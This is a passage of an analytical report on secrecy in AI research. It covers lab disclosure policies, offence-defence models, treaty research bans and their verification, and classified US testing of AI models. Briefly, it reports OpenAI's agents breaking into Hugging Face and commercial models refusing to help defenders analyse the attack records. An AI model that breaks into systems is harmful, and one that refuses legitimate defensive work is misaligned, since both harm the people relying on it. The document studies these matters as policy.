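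MIRI kept most of this work private. *2018 update our new research directions* (Soares, 2018) called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI as the first research organisation in the field to stop publishing all its findings.

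Soares, who was MIRI's executive director, worried that ideas for controlling AI might also help people build it. He could not tell in advance whether MIRI would find ideas like interval arithmetic or ideas like probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors in a calculation and doesn't make computers faster, so an idea of that kind would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning.

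His other main reason was that the researchers had noticed themselves flinching from ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, where everyone understood that the discussion would stay private. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and decide later whether it was safe to publish.

Soares expected this secrecy to have drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, would get less outside criticism of its work, and would have less to show donors. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the experiment would at least produce data on what happens when a research group keeps its work secret.

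MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the main private project had "largely failed". Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Ambitious research often fails whether or not anyone publishes it, so the failure is weak evidence against secrecy. But because MIRI kept the details private, outsiders couldn't help work out which explanation was right, and another group could repeat the same mistake without knowing it. MIRI (2024) described scaling back its research ambitions and hiring for communications and technical governance, and it has since proposed an international treaty on AI.

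### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. It published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the largest one to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Larger versions followed in May and August. The largest came out in November, 264 days after the announcement according to Commey (2026) in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

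OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 to give researchers time to study misuse and find ways to detect machine-written text. By November 2019 it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That doesn't show that the delay prevented any, and GPT-2 was so weak by later standards that it may never have been very dangerous.

In August, before the delay ended, two recent Brown University graduates released their own version of the model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Rediscovery had therefore taken about six months. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also tried to copy the model and planned to publish the result, which could have ended the secret early, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others.

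OpenAI was only modestly secretive about GPT-2. It announced what it was withholding, released a weaker version for study, and ended the restriction within nine months. Governments have rarely done any of these things with classified documents.

### Conjecture's three levels

Leahy went on to run Conjecture, a London company that does alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covered only information that might speed up development of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. Staff had to label each project secret, private or public. They could discuss a secret project only with named individuals, and a private one only with certain groups.

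The company justified this by calculating that if each of 30 employees has a 99 percent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all 30 do is 0.99³⁰, or 74 percent. At 95 percent each it falls to 21 percent, and at 90 percent to 4 percent. The company therefore adopted a need-to-know rule, and ideally an employee without a need to know would not even learn how many secret projects existed. Staff were also supposed to hide the company's interest in using published techniques to train models faster, because revealing it might draw attention to those techniques, a risk known as an attention hazard.

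Conjecture's rules made it much easier to start a secret than to end one, a problem they shared with government classification. Anyone could ask to make a new project secret, and the person in charge of the policy needed a good reason to refuse. Making a project public required agreement from all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders, whom the company had not finished choosing when it published the policy. The rules set no expiry dates. Conjecture also restricted whole projects and code repositories because individual ideas were too hard to track. It acknowledged that this would restrict more than necessary, but accepted that in exchange for having fewer secrets to manage.

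Leahy, as coordinator, had access to every secret. He settled disputes about who else could learn one and decided whether a leak was deliberate. Anyone who leaked a secret deliberately would be dismissed. If Leahy was the suspect, the next colleague in the chain of succession would judge him, perhaps with outside help. Conjecture published its rules, let staff admit that they were keeping secrets, and planned to discuss the policy with all of them every quarter. But nobody outside the company had a right to check whether a particular secret deserved protection.

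### Safety and commercial reasons together

The large AI companies' motives for secrecy are harder to judge than those of MIRI, which had nothing to sell. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, cites a 2023 interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, suggested that AI's culture of open publishing might have to end. Anthropic said the same year that it rarely published work on capabilities because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. Both companies had safety reasons, but withholding their methods also keeps them from competitors.

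In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, hardware and training data, citing both the competitive landscape and safety. Readers could not tell which details OpenAI would have published without competitors.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. The newspaper's sources mostly described the aim as protecting Google's position. A former employee said that DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a rival. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked such papers and said it gave other companies time to fix flaws before it published them.

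A six-month wait is shorter than most periods of official secrecy, and it might slow misuse even if Google only wants to stay ahead. Keeping secrets for safety can also be profitable. Commey points out that a company that keeps its model behind a paid service keeps its subscription income and its users' data whether or not the public is any safer. It may therefore restrict access more than is best for society. A company that wants its model to become the industry standard has the opposite incentive, and may release too much if the harm from misuse falls on other people.

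So knowing why a company withholds something does not settle whether it should.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then both at Oxford, noted that AI researchers were borrowing their ideas about disclosure from computer security. Many people in that field think that publishing a flaw helps defenders more than attackers, because a software company that learns of a flaw can usually write a fix and send it to millions of users. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that disclosure might not favor defenders in this way in AI.

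They wanted researchers to ask first whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, in which case publishing it gives them little. If not, the next question is whether attackers have the skill to understand and use it. The same questions apply to defenders, who also need a fix that works and a way to get it to everyone at risk.

The last condition is often the hardest to meet in AI. A model that writes convincing lies or imitates voices exploits a weakness in people, which can't be patched like software. People who study AI-written propaganda therefore have nobody to warn who could fix the weakness the way the DNA companies fixed their screening software.

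Shevlane and Dafoe did not say how to weigh these factors against each other, and their argument does not favour secrecy in every case. But it does mean that anyone who assumes openness must help defenders in AI because it often does in software needs to justify that assumption.

### A model of whom secrecy delays

Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* models two of these factors mathematically. It concerns the release of an AI model that people could use for both attack and defence, though much of the reasoning also applies to dangerous findings. If a company withholds the model, sophisticated attackers such as foreign intelligence agencies will look for a substitute. They might build one, steal one or use a rival company's. Ordinary defenders, such as hospitals and volunteer programmers, will look for one too.

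Commey assumes that attackers and defenders each have a constant chance per unit of time of finding a substitute, with rate λ_S for attackers and λ_D for defenders. For a group with rate λ, the average wait is 1/λ, and the chance of having a substitute within t years is 1 − e^(−λt).

In this model, withholding delays attackers more than defenders only if the attackers' rate, λ_S, is lower than the defenders' rate, λ_D. If attackers are faster, they have the capability for longer than defenders, and secrecy gives them an advantage.

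With Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, attackers wait an average of 1.05 years for a substitute and defenders wait 1.43. The chance of having found one after a year is 61 percent for attackers (1 − e^(−0.95)) and 50 percent for defenders (1 − e^(−0.70)). If the company had released the model at the start, both figures would be 100 percent, an increase of 39 percentage points for attackers and 50 for defenders.

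The table adds two of Commey's other examples. The last two columns show the added chance of access multiplied by the model's usefulness to each group, which is 1 unless the table lists another value.

| Case | Attackers' rate | Defenders' rate | Gain to attackers from release | Gain to defenders from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers slightly faster | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Attackers much slower | 0.20 | 1.50 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
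| Attackers faster, and the model five times as useful to them | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

In the second case, release would help attackers almost four times as much as defenders, so withholding looks sensible. In the third, attackers gain more from release than defenders even though they find substitutes faster, because they can do much more with the model.

Withholding a model can be right even if it barely slows a foreign state, because it stops petty criminals. They may have almost no chance of finding a substitute, so a public release gives them nearly the full benefit. A company also can't take a model back once people have downloaded it.

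Commey also works out when managed access succeeds. Suppose chosen defenders get the model first and put protection in place at rate μ, while attackers find a substitute at rate λ_S. The chance that defenders finish before attackers find one, and before a public release after τ years, is μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)). If defenders need about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and attackers about a year (λ_S = 0.95), a one-year head start works 70 percent of the time. If defenders need two years and attackers three months, it works 11 percent of the time, and even an unlimited head start would not raise the chance above 1 in 9.

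Commey compared whole policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing the model with safeguards was best in 44 percent of them, a head start for defenders in 31 percent, permanent restriction in 18 percent, and release with minimal safeguards in 7 percent. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend on the range of assumptions. Permanent restriction was best in only 8 percent of cases when he narrowed the range and in 32 percent when he widened it. Nobody has measured the rates, so Commey's model can't show which policy a company should choose. But a company that claims secrecy will gain time should at least be able to estimate how long attackers and defenders would each take.

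Some evidence suggests the head start is short. The UK AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Commey cautions that the gap between release dates isn't the same as the time an attacker needs.

Restrictions can also obstruct defenders while they are responding to an attack. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with an open-weight model on their own computers.

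### How secrecy norms go wrong

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who had worked at Conjecture, at first supported strong secrecy norms and later turned against them. He argues in an essay that people who keep an idea secret never find out whether it is any good. He writes that people told him many times that they had an idea that might greatly advance AI. When he finally heard the idea, it had often been in public papers for years, with mixed results. These people had seldom searched the literature, because they saw little point in researching an idea they didn't intend to use. The essay does not name the organisations where he saw problems.

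Having a dangerous secret also brings researchers prestige, because they appear both brilliant and responsible and nobody can check. Hinting at a dangerous idea therefore gains them status, whereas an official who stamps a memo Secret is avoiding blame. Neither is likely to be penalised for being wrong. Millidge saw access to secrets become a mark of rank within organisations, and some people even hesitated to share papers that were already public.

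He also thinks leaders can abuse these norms by defending a decision with reasons they say are too dangerous to share, or by stopping employees from telling each other about bad behaviour. He argues that secrecy is a poor way to make progress, because most advances in AI have come from a large, scattered group of people. If access to new methods had been limited to the experts of 2012, most of the people who have since improved them would never have entered the field.

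Millidge would let people call an idea an information hazard only if they had strong evidence for four things:

1. It advances AI capabilities more than a typical paper at a leading conference.
2. It works on real systems at large scale.
3. The field does not already know about it.
4. It has no value for safety.

These conditions would prevent most false alarms, but they are probably too strict. To get strong evidence that a method works at scale, a researcher has to build and test it, which usually involves more people and creates the thing they were worried about. The fourth condition would also rule out secrecy for a result that helps attackers enormously if it also helps safety slightly.

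The best argument for secrecy norms is that a group needs them before it knows which of its ideas are dangerous. Wasil and colleagues add the familiar point that publication can't be undone. Waiting may also do little harm. If an idea is wrong, the world loses little by not hearing it, and if it is both right and fairly obvious, someone else will soon publish it. This reasoning works best for ideas that would mainly make AI more powerful and badly for safety research, where a year's delay may set other researchers back a year.

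Millidge accepts that some hazards are real, and says that someone who found a way to train models 100 times faster should generally not share it. He relies on personal observation and does not count how often secrets turned out to be worthless, and people with good secrets may not have told him about them. Still, he describes much the same incentives that lead officials to overclassify, and biosecurity researchers have made similar complaints about their own field.

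One remedy is to show secret ideas to a few trusted outsiders. Millidge thinks such a group would be overwhelmed with requests, and that a small circle would never produce most of the insights the field needs. The second objection is strong if the group is supposed to do the research, but much weaker if it only has to judge whether an idea is new and dangerous.

### Review committees

Wasil and colleagues proposed that AI companies set up review boards drawn from their own safety and security teams. Researchers would answer a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing. They would store withheld findings in a private, time-stamped archive so they could later prove when they had made a discovery, much as Breit's committee let journals keep the original dates on fission papers. But all the board members would work for the company whose findings they were reviewing.

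Navaie proposes a committee for each decision to withhold something, which would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. If the work involved trade secrets, a company could replace the outside expert with its own safety staff, but it would still need a named external reviewer for any claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk. A standing body that kept minutes would handle results that companies use to justify releasing a model.

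The committee would have to write down who might misuse the material, how they might do it, how much harm they could cause, and whether redaction or limited sharing would be enough. It would also choose one of four levels of disclosure, from full publication to delayed release, and set a date or condition for reviewing the decision. Any missing part would be reason enough to refuse the restriction. A public log would then record what kind of material the committee had withheld, at what level, until when, and who had signed.

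Navaie's model is the ethics board that reviews medical experiments, but several of the requirements resemble attempts to reform classification.

| Navaie's requirement | Closest precedent in US classification |
|---|---|
| A written account of the threat and likely harm | The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's written justifications |
| A date or condition for reconsidering | The declassification date in Obama's order |
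| Appeal to a new committee, at least half of whose members took no part in the first decision | The interagency appeals panel |
| A public entry for every restriction | None. The government published only totals, and stopped after 2017 |

The log is the most valuable addition. With a log, outsiders would know that a restriction existed and whom to ask about it. They did not know that OpenAI's exit agreements existed, for example. They could also count a laboratory's restrictions and see how many had passed their review dates. An attacker might learn something from an entry, but a broad category such as "attack prompts" would reveal very little.

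The committee's questions might also help to distinguish safety restrictions from commercial ones. The questions are about misuse, so a company that only wanted to protect its lead would have to invent a threat or admit its real reason. However, Navaie uses the same four levels of disclosure for commercial secrets and dangerous ones, and the log would not have to show whether a restriction was for safety or commercial reasons. The log would be much more useful if it included this.

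Much would still depend on trust. The log would contain only the restrictions that someone had submitted, so if a company never wrote up an embarrassing safety failure, there would be nothing to review. Navaie also proposes random checks, but they would mostly apply to published papers and funded projects. Navaie does not say who would choose the outside members, and a company could keep inviting people who tend to agree with it. Committee members would have to sign their names, which might make them more careful, but outsiders could not read the evidence behind their decisions.

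The review date requires someone to reconsider the restriction, but the material stays restricted if nobody does. Anyone could challenge an overdue restriction, and a new committee would then have to hear the case. But the American appeals panel's backlog shows that a right to appeal does little without funding for enough reviewers.

The hardest problem for Navaie's proposal is getting companies to take part. A company that accepts slow reviews and hostile checks of its work may fall behind competitors that don't. Navaie suggests that conferences and journals require the paperwork before accepting safety papers, and that funders spend 5 to 10 percent of their safety budgets on attempts to refute important claims. Regulators and large customers could also ask for the paperwork before they approve or buy a model. Conferences and funders have little influence over a company that neither wants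 to publish nor needs a grant, so for the largest AI companies, much would depend on regulators and customers.

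## Proposals to restrict AI research by law or treaty

A law could bind AI companies that would never volunteer for Navaie's review committees. The most detailed proposals come from MIRI, which used to keep its own research private. MIRI now wants governments to stop certain research everywhere. Its researchers have drafted an international agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every kind of thinking) until it can be built safely. They admit that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

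### Why limits on chips may not be enough

AI models improve because developers use more computing power and find better algorithms, the procedures for training and running a model. Governments can track computing power through chips, which are expensive and come from a few manufacturers. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that if governments limited only computing power, better algorithms would gradually offset the limit.

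The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years (3^4.2 ≈ 100), and someone could then train it without telling the authorities. Regulators could keep lowering the thresholds, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

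Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at once. A future approach to AI might need far less computing than current methods. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement therefore calls limits on large training runs a solid start but adds limits on research.

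This is a good argument that chip controls would weaken over time, but it is weaker evidence of how fast. The threefold trend comes from years when companies could run huge experiments, and algorithms might improve more slowly without them. The case for restricting research also depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but justify them by the risk of human extinction, which many experts put at around 10 percent.

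### The treaty's restricted research

The first version appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, its drafters say that they are not policymakers and offer the text as an illustration. *Article VIII* of that draft lists five kinds of "restricted research":

1. Improvements to the methods for creating frontier models that would make models more capable, or AI more efficient to develop or use.
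2. Methods for training a model on scattered computers or on consumer hardware.
3. Approaches to AI other than machine learning.
4. Advances in manufacturing AI chips.
5. Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Some of this research could bring superintelligence closer. Some would also make a secret project harder to find, since better chips use less electricity for the same work and training spread across many sites needs no large data centre.

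A new international agency would sort all restricted research into "controlled" and "banned". Scientists could continue controlled research, but governments would have to monitor it and let the agency review it. Banned research would have to stop, and no country could fund, teach or publish it. The draft doesn't specify which of the five kinds of research belong in which group, so the agency would make some of the most important decisions after countries had signed.

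The agency's research division could also redefine the categories. In urgent cases its director-general could move the boundary immediately, but after 30 days the change would need approval from a majority of a 15-member council. Five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected countries.

In the revised agreement by Scher and colleagues, the council would initially have two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. An emergency restriction would lapse after 30 days unless both approved it. But both would also have to approve any loosening of the original restrictions, so either could keep harmless research restricted indefinitely.

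The revision explicitly permits research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, if it does not advance general abilities. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give written approval for any training run above 10²² operations. These runs could use only techniques on an approved list, so a new technique would be barred from them until it was approved.

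### Banning research and keeping it secret

Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act, the Invention Secrecy Act and export controls as precedents. Those laws mainly control who may learn or share information. Under the Atomic Energy Act, for example, the US government continued its own nuclear research and built the hydrogen bomb. Article VIII would ban certain research for governments as well as companies, so if everyone complied, nobody would have the results.

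A successful ban on research would leave spies with no findings to steal. It would also lengthen rediscovery time, because nobody could lawfully look for the same thing. Secrecy, by contrast, lets the people who made a discovery use it to race ahead. But secrecy is quicker to reverse, because a government can publish what it knows straight away, whereas after a ban is lifted someone still has to do the research.

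Other countries also have more trouble telling whether research has stopped than whether it has become secret. Flerov could infer a secret bomb project from the papers missing from Western journals. Under Article VIII, papers on banned research would stop appearing whether or not a country was obeying the treaty, so rivals could not use the missing papers to judge its compliance.

Article VIII combines a ban with secrecy, since it forbids teaching and publishing banned research as well as doing it. The restriction on publishing would probably be the hardest part to defend in U.S. courts.

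### What the First Amendment allows

Mark and Scher analysed a narrower proposal, a law that would let officials classify AI research done outside the government. They concluded that using such a law to stop publication would be a "classic prior restraint", the kind of censorship that US courts are least willing to allow. Aaron Scher also helped draft the treaty.

Classifying a document does not by itself stop a newspaper from printing it. The Pentagon Papers were already classified when the *New York Times* got them, and the government still had to ask the courts to stop publication. According to Mark and Scher, to block publication of AI research, the government would have to show that it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. They expect judges to apply this standard, although it comes from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion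 in the Pentagon Papers case rather than the Court's opinion.

A paper on a better training algorithm would have trouble meeting this test. The harm might well be irreparable, but it would not be direct, because someone would first have to train a model with the algorithm and the model would then have to do damage. The harm also would not be immediate if those steps took months or years.

Mark and Scher also thought in 2025 that the government lacked hard evidence of AI's destructive power, whereas it had plenty for nuclear weapons. Government lawyers could now cite the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but that is evidence of what a finished model can do, and they would still have to connect the harm to a particular paper. The order against *The Progressive* would help them only a little, because it binds no other court.

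Their analysis also suggests that the treaty restricts the material with the strongest legal protection. Algorithms are probably protected speech, because people write, read and discuss them, as Daniel Bernstein did with his encryption program. A model's weights are billions or trillions of numbers that people do not use to exchange ideas, so Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect them. The government might therefore find it easier to restrict a finished model than the research behind it. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the status of weights unclear and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections regardless.

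Licensing models would also be easier to defend because courts can accept a licensing system if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and if the government has to justify each refusal. Courts may not require proof of an imminent disaster either. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a law that stopped an American group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two designated terrorist organisations, without requiring the government to prove that either was about to attack the United States.

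Signing a treaty would not remove these limits, because a treaty cannot override the Constitution.

### The Atomic Energy Act as an administrative model

Mark and Scher think the president could not set up a classification scheme for private AI research without Congress. The Supreme Court now expects clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic or political importance, and no agency has permission to set up such a scheme.

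Some proposals to restrict AI research use the Atomic Energy Act as a model for granting the legal authority to do so, because Congress used it to put a single agency in charge of secrecy for a whole subject. A similar law for AI could reuse existing penalties and declassification procedures.

The new agency would also have to issue rules quickly. A major federal rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 60 days in public comment and another 90 days in a second review, a total of 240 days, not counting drafting. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, threefold a year, the computing needed for a given ability would fall by about half in that time (3^(240/365) ≈ 2.1). Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI classification from both White House review and public comment.

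Skipping public comment would save months, but researchers can use the comment period to warn officials that a definition is too broad. Congress could instead let an urgent rule take effect immediately and require a comment period afterwards. The rule would expire unless the agency answered the comments.

The nuclear precedent is also weaker for AI than it looks. Mark and Scher note that there are no widely publicised reports of anyone other than a state having a nuclear weapon, and suggest that secrecy may have helped. The scarcity of enriched uranium and plutonium probably helped more. As they acknowledge, people can begin AI research on a personal computer, so restrictions on AI would have to rely more on secrecy. Article VIII goes much further than their advice to Congress, which is to avoid blanket research bans and concentrate on dangers that meet the strict constitutional test.

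### How inspectors might check

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways for governments to check that others are obeying research restrictions, or to make violations less likely.

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, AI review of code, prepublication review |
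| Monitored chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods |
| Spread of tools and knowledge | 3 | Securing algorithms and models that can do AI research |

Under prepublication review, high-risk researchers would submit their results to inspectors, who might use software to look for restricted work. This could catch honest mistakes but not a secret project, which would have no reason to submit anything.

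Whistleblowers are more promising for finding secret projects. Scher's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. But a project with only a few committed members might never produce a whistleblower.

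Such a project might not need much equipment. Scher cites research by Peter Barnett, a colleague at MIRI, on the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers produced about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 AI chips provide. In total operations, the threshold was around 10²¹, which eight H100s running at half speed could perform in about three days.

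The treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a group could spend about half that on enough chips for many of these discoveries and stay well within the limit. Lowering the limit to eight would not solve the problem, because Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting a group when it tried to use its discovery. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need more computing power to find out which are worth pursuing. If the group moved to a monitored data centre, inspectors could check its code for unfamiliar methods. A government with its own secret data centre could avoid this check, and Scher considers such data centres the hardest problem.

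Enforcement would depend heavily on watching people. Scher thinks this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance the most capable models. He guesses that banning the research would cut the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. Most companies and universities would probably obey, and investors would leave.

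AI could undermine this strategy by doing the research itself. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model but few or no human experts, so inspectors would have fewer people to interview and there would be fewer potential whistleblowers. Inspectors could monitor AI systems more closely than people without raising the same privacy objections, but only on chips they knew about. The longer governments wait to reach an agreement, the more likely capable models are to be in circulation already.

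### How far the restrictions might spread

Article VIII is broad even as written. It covers research that makes AI more efficient to use, which could include work that helps a hospital run an existing model on cheaper computers. It also covers every approach to AI outside machine learning. MIRI's own search for a new way to build AI would probably have counted as restricted research.

Scher and colleagues say they want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible. They expect little damage outside AI but accept that the rules may have to be fairly broad within it. They also concede that their definition of AI may be too wide and should explicitly exclude obviously safe software such as spellcheckers. Researchers could ask the agency whether their work was allowed.

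These safeguards are useful, but the agency's staff would have the same incentive to restrict too much as officials who classify documents. The emergency power would strengthen that incentive, since the director-general may use it when inaction poses a security risk, which will usually be a reason to tighten the rules. Article VIII sets no expiry date for bans and gives researchers no right to appeal.

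A precise list of banned methods would make the boundary clearer for honest researchers, but it would also create an attention hazard by revealing to secret projects which ideas experts consider most promising. If the agency kept the list vague, cautious researchers would avoid even permitted work near the boundary, as American physicists did after 1946.

### What safety research might lose

Methods that make AI safer, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably, often make it more capable too. Article VIII covers improvements to this kind of training, so the agency could ban a safety technique because it also improves capabilities. The revised agreement lets officials exempt safety evaluations from the limits on training, but tests of existing models are easier to exempt than research that changes how people train new ones.

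Some people who want to slow AI down still oppose a research ban because they think researchers could learn more by studying stronger models under tight controls, and could use those models as assistants. Scher and colleagues reply that this is a gamble, because early models might be too weak to solve the hardest safety problems and stronger ones might be too dangerous to use. Researchers would also need either models they could trust or a way to get useful work from untrusted ones.

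A complete halt could waste years if there is a level at which AI can do valuable safety research without itself being a serious threat. Otherwise, the lost research would have been of little use. The agreement's division between controlled and banned research leaves room for a compromise, because the agency could put most safety work in the controlled category, though the draft does not require it to.

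### Who would check the authority

The first draft would have created a conference of all member countries, each with one vote, to set overall policy. Its Article IX would have let the agency interview researchers, place auditors in their organisations and monitor where they lived and worked. These measures would have applied to people in neighbouring fields as well as those who had worked on restricted topics.

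The revised agreement drops the conference and gives control to the United States and China. This may make the agreement easier for the two countries to accept, but it leaves fewer outsiders to object if both want to overreach. A researcher's home government could supervise interviews, which gives the researcher some protection if that government is on their side.

Scher and colleagues answer the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that, without the agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence with hardly any public oversight. They also suggest narrow legal powers, control by several countries, and transparency. If their forecast is right, it is a strong argument for some kind of agreement, but it doesn't show that this one has enough safeguards. Scher himself warns that governments could misuse the verification methods for political repression or to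 suppress legitimate research.

Two details would make misuse harder to expose. The agreement protects whistleblowers who report violations or risks of human extinction, but someone who reported that the agency was banning harmless research would not clearly qualify. To protect confidential information, Scher and colleagues suggest a rule, used by intelligence agencies, against passing on shared information without the supplier's permission. They note that this rule can keep information even from oversight bodies.

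National courts could provide some of the missing oversight, because each country would punish its own researchers. American judges sometimes reject weak national security claims. In late August 2026 a federal judge ruled for Anthropic against the Department of War, and *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026) treats the decision as a warning to officials who make flimsy allegations against companies. But a judge can only examine a ban if someone challenges it and the government has to produce its evidence. An international agreement could provide for both by letting researchers appeal to people who are cleared to see the evidence and do not work for the agency.

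## Classified tests of AI models in the United States

In 2026 the US government began to restrict AI models and keep test results secret. It did this through an executive order, an export rule and requests to companies, without a treaty or a new law from Congress.

### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Much of the order concerns ordinary cyber defence. For example, it sets up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate their searches for software flaws and distribute patches. Section 3 deals with testing AI models.

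It directs several agencies, including the NSA, to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies must also decide how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, makes the determination. He must consult other officials, including the White House's national cyber director, but doesn't need their agreement. The sentence that gives him this power follows a clause about setting the threshold, so it is slightly unclear whether he sets the threshold, rules on each model, or both.

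Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies. They can then give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days. The public may have to wait longer than 30 days, since the partners get the model first.

Taking part is voluntary, and section 3 does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing AI models. But officials keep their powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to restrict two Anthropic models. The order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer who objected to the NSA's decision would need another legal basis to sue.

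When Trump signed the order, the White House posted a statement, quoted by PBS News, saying "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". It said such oversight would chill free speech and innovation. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction but worried that it was vague about how the NSA would choose models.

### Should the tests be secret?

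Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but accepts one good reason for classifying the tests, which is that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. If an attacker learned that officials test for ten kinds of attack, he could work on an eleventh. Publishing the tests would also make them less useful, because a developer could train a model on the questions to raise its score, or keep the model just below a known threshold to avoid review.

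These are good reasons to hide the test questions and perhaps the exact threshold, but much weaker reasons to hide how many models the NSA has tested, how many it has designated, or what broad abilities it looks for. In its process for reporting software flaws, the government already publishes the rules and some totals but keeps the details secret.

Hickok mainly objects that almost no outsiders can check the results. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give any role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. She also doesn't expect freedom-of-information requests to produce the criteria or the results. Smaller companies, academics and journalists therefore can't find out what the threshold is, how officials set it, or whether they apply it consistently. A company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model will have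 trouble contesting a standard it can't read. Hickok points out that the government's safety rules for drugs and vehicles, by contrast, involve some mix of published criteria, public comment, and records that courts or independent experts can eventually review.

Congress could still ask for an audit or hold closed hearings, but someone in Congress would have to know what to ask. Most members learned very little that way about the NSA's collection of telephone records.

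Outside checks are especially important because the NSA runs the tests and, as with EternalBlue, can benefit from a flaw that it finds and doesn't report. A model that is good at finding flaws would give the agency many more decisions about whether to report them. The practical argument for using the NSA anyway is that no other federal agency has the skills and staff to test the best models for dangerous abilities, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The NSA's deputy director wants access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

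Secrecy also makes rumours hard to correct. In June Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said Rudd had told him that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". *The Economist* repeated the remark, and alarmed speculation spread online. The magazine's defence editor later wrote that, according to a US official, Warner had misunderstood and the NSA had been using Mythos in an authorised exercise to test the security of internal networks. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reported both versions. No published test result shows which is closer to the truth.

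### CAISI stops publishing

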